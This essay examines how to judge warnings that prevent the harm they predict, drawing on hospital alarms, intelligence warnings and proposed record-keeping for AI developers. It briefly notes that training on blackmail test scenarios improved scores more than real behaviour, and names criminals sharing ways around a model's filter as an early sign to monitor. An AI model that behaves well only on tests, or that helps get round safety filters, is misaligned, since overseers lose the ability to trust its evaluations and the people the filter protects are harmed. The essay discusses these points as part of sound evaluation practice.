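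In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out that the better a medical model and the treatment that follows its predictions, the faster the model will seem to degrade. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the predicted drop doesn't happen, and the program appears to have overestimated the risk. Staff may then stop trusting the program and abandon it, even though it was saving patients.

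Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often staff follow the program's advice. If staff follow the advice closely and the program's accuracy drops, the drop may be a sign of success. But staff could follow bad advice just as closely, so the measurement shows only that they acted.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem mathematically. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast of crime in one district may lead police to patrol there and deter it. The pattern of outcomes therefore depends on which prediction people receive, whereas ordinary statistics treats that pattern as fixed. They call a prediction stable if it is the best one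 for the outcomes it brings about.

A stable prediction can still be a bad warning. Suppose hospital staff work harder when the announced risk is higher, so that every 10 percentage points of announced risk prevent 6 deteriorations per 100 patients:

| Announced risk | Patients who deteriorate, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 16% | 30 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 16 |

If the hospital announces 40% and then corrects the figure to match each new result, it will announce 16%, then 30%, 22% and 27%, and eventually settle at 25%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated correction settles in this way if outcomes do not react too strongly to the prediction and the measure of error meets certain conditions. The 25% forecast is accurate, but 9 more patients in every 100 deteriorate than if the hospital had kept announcing 40%.

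University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports a similar result from a simulation of 130,000 critical care admissions at two American hospital systems. Retraining a model on patients whose care it had already influenced could improve the model at first and then make it worse. The researchers recommended that hospitals track which patients the predictions had affected. A later analyst could then separate those patients from the rest.

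High accuracy does not prove that a model is beneficial either. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die even sooner, which makes the model better at predicting who will survive. The paper also shows that if a model's stated risks match the results both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed nothing. For example, an alarm would have no value if it predicted that 40% of patients would deteriorate and 40% still did after doctors began using it, even though its predictions would be perfectly accurate.

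### Warnings of war

Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty, because an enemy can respond to a warning too. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on an attacker who cancels a plan because the victim is now prepared. The analysts who predicted the attack helped prevent it, but people trust them less because their prediction turned out to be false.

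Israel's experience in 1973 shows the harm this can do. According to Betts, the Israeli command thought an attack more probable that May than it did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his own intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he could no longer persuade his colleagues. Betts describes Elazar as having been "proved wrong" in May. But Israel had raised its readiness that spring, and the absence of an attack does not by itself show whether the higher readiness deterred one or none was coming.

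The opposite case is the American warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* calls it a success "by any fair measure", because US intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing. They also published much of their intelligence, and the head of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. If the warning had persuaded Russia to call off the invasion, it would have looked less accurate even though it had done more good.

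Scoring people by accuracy also rewards those who never warn of anything. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and told worried colleagues every year that there would be no war. He said he was "only wrong twice". The two errors were the world wars, but his success rate was still about 96%.

Chan (1979) concluded in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that warnings should be judged by how governments used them as well as by their accuracy. Chan also cautioned that studies made after a surprise attack have important biases of their own. Christoph Meyer of King's College London questioned the common claim that governments ignore plentiful, good and timely warnings of conflict. The college's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* reports that he wondered whether researchers had exaggerated the quality of those warnings and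 underestimated how hard it was to know whom to believe.

An agency can also claim too much. War Room, a US Army War College podcast, introduces an interview with Betts with the claim that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones. That may be true, but the number of attacks prevented depends on how many of the thwarted plots would have collapsed by themselves.

### Forecasts for action and for inaction

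The simplest remedy is to give two forecasts. The hospital could predict that 40 of the 100 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment and 10 with it. The Imperial College team did something like this for Covid-19.

Observers can check a forecast only for the course of action people take. If a forecaster gives patients a 10% risk with treatment and a 40% risk without it, and doctors treat everybody, observers can score the 10% but not the 40%. A forecaster who wants people to act can therefore exaggerate the danger of inaction without getting a worse score. Scoring the same forecaster on warnings that people ignored would help only a little, because people tend to ignore the mild ones.

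A hospital could test the 40% figure by withholding the extra treatment from a few randomly chosen patients. Suppose it flags 1,000 patients and leaves 50 of them on ordinary care. About 20 of those 50 will deteriorate, compared with 5 if they had received the treatment, so the test harms about 15 patients. The hospital learns that the untreated risk is probably between 26% and 54%, which is enough to rule out the poor alarm in the first table.

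Leaving 50 people without the treatment is indefensible if doctors already have good evidence that the treatment prevents deaths. If nobody knows whether it helps or hurts, a trial is fair to both groups, and treating everyone may be the more reckless choice.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest an easier comparison, which is to give the alarm to some wards or hospitals, chosen at random, and not to others. If the hospital can't install it everywhere at once, the wards that get it last can serve as the comparison. The main drawback is that such trials can take years, and the program may be out of date by the end. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes another easier option, a "silent trial", in which the program makes predictions about real patients but staff do not see them. Patients still get ordinary care, so the record shows what happens when nobody responds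 to the alarm. But if the alarm works, some patients will suffer harm during the silent trial that a visible alarm would have prevented.

Statisticians can also estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records by comparing treated and untreated patients who were otherwise alike. This harms nobody, but it works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If doctors treated the patients who looked worst and nobody wrote down how they looked, the estimate will be wrong.

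### Signs, disproofs and near misses

A forecaster can name early signs of the danger in advance. The most useful signs are ones the mitigation can't affect. A blood sample taken before treatment shows how ill the patient was, whatever the doctors do next. Similarly, an army that plans to invade has to move fuel and field hospitals to the border, and this leaves traces even if the army later turns back.

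We can know that a sign is reliable only if somebody has seen it come before the harm in earlier cases, and a new danger may have no earlier cases. People can also learn to hide a sign once they know that others are watching for it. A developer can even remove one by accident. For example, training on scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail tests improved the test results much more than the model's behaviour elsewhere.

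Forecasters should also say which result would show that the fear was wrong. In the hospital's test, they could agree beforehand to withdraw the 40% figure if fewer than 13 of the 50 patients on ordinary care deteriorate. If the true risk is 40%, there is only about a 1% chance that bad luck will force them to withdraw it. If the true risk is 10%, they will almost certainly have to withdraw it. Agreeing to this takes away excuses the forecasters could otherwise have made, which gives them a reason to choose a test they can't fail, so it is better if a critic helps to set it.

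Near misses also provide evidence if people report them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional mistakes they promptly report. A drawback is that some careless people escape punishment. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report.

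Weather forecasters often have to explain why a storm they warned of did no damage. *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that people who prepared for such a storm can feel foolish, and that the public confuses false alarms with near misses. It recommends that agencies be more open about why some warnings turn out to be false alarms. An agency can publish the storm's track to show how close it came if it turned aside 20 kilometres from the town, and should say so if the storm never formed.

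### Records for AI

AI developers already keep or have proposed several of the records that a later investigator would need. Each would help with a different question:

| Record | Question it would help to answer later |
|---|---|
| Published capability threshold | Did the developer do what it had said it would do when a model became this capable? |
| Risk report (a dated account of how dangerous a developer thinks its models are, and why) | Did the evidence at the time justify the fear? |
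| Safety case | Why did the developer think the model was safe enough, and was that reason sound? |
| Notes of an outside evaluator who works inside the company | Did versions that the public never used behave as the developer reported? |
| Preserved older model | What would the model have done without its safeguards, or in a newer test? |
| Dated log of who could use the model, and with which safeguards | Which users and periods can serve as an unprotected comparison? |

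Thresholds are useful only if people can still find the version that applied at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development or release, and that the companies may change the policies as they learn more. Such changes can be sensible, but a reader who finds only the newest version will judge an old decision by a standard set later.

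The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. A model shelved before release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, could fall outside rules of this kind. Shelved models need the fullest record because the public has the least evidence of its own about them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

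If no harm occurs, how investigators should interpret that depends on which argument the developer made in its safety case. If it argued that the model could not help with a crime, a year without incidents is not evidence that the filter worked. If it argued that the model could help but the filter would stop people, investigators know to test both claims. However, a safety case has to establish only that the system is safe, so a developer with a very good filter could make its case without finding out whether the model could help with a crime without it. To be useful later, the case should therefore include a test with the safeguards off.

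An outside evaluator working inside an AI company can see a model before the company changes it, which reduces the need to trust the company's account. But the evaluator depends on the company for access, may have to keep its secrets, and may come to share its outlook. Short visits are of little use, as Apollo found when it had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. If the evaluator could stay longer and publish the main results, the company would lose some control over bad news.

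If a forecast is too sensitive to publish, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it, as Anthropic did for unrepaired software flaws. But a developer could hash ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, so an outsider should keep a numbered list of every hash.

Preserving a model for investigators means keeping its parameters, its instructions, its filters and the software through which it used tools, because a change in any of these can change what it does. Storing a model costs little compared with training it, but a thief could steal a dangerous model from storage.

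### A template for one warning

Suppose a developer fears that untrained people could use its new model to break into the networks of small firms. It plans to release the model with a filter. Before the release, it could write down the following, here with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feared harm | Break-ins at 200 or more small firms within a year, by people who could not have managed them without the model |
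| Baseline | The same release without the filter |
| Belief that the danger is real | 50% |
| Forecast without the filter | An 80% chance of the harm if the danger is real, so 40% overall |
| Forecast with the filter | An 8% chance if the danger is real, so 4% overall, because tests suggest that the filter removes nine-tenths of the risk |
| Test that could show the fear was wrong | 400 untrained volunteers attack a practice network, half with the unfiltered model and half with only a search engine. The developer expects the first group's success rate to be 30 percentage points higher, and will withdraw the warning if the gap is under 10 |
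| Early sign | Criminals offering each other ways around the filter, which an outside firm counts every month |
| Near misses | Attacks on real firms that got past the filter and that only one further barrier stopped, reported to the outside evaluator within ten days |
| Unprotected comparison | The first open-weight model that does as well in the volunteer test, with a count of break-ins in the year after its release |
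| What to keep | The model, the filter, the test materials and the access log, with a copy of the test results at an outside body |
| What a quiet year will mean | With the filter on, belief in the danger falls from 50% to 48%. If a year with the open-weight model is also quiet, it falls to about 16% |
| Review | Two years after the release, by somebody whom the developer and a named critic choose together |

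The entry on quiet years matters most, because both sides commit to it before either knows the result. The 16% estimate depends on small firms being as easy to attack when the open-weight model arrives as they were at the first release. If they have improved their defences by then, a quiet year will be weaker evidence about the original danger, so the outside firm should also count how many of them still run the old software.
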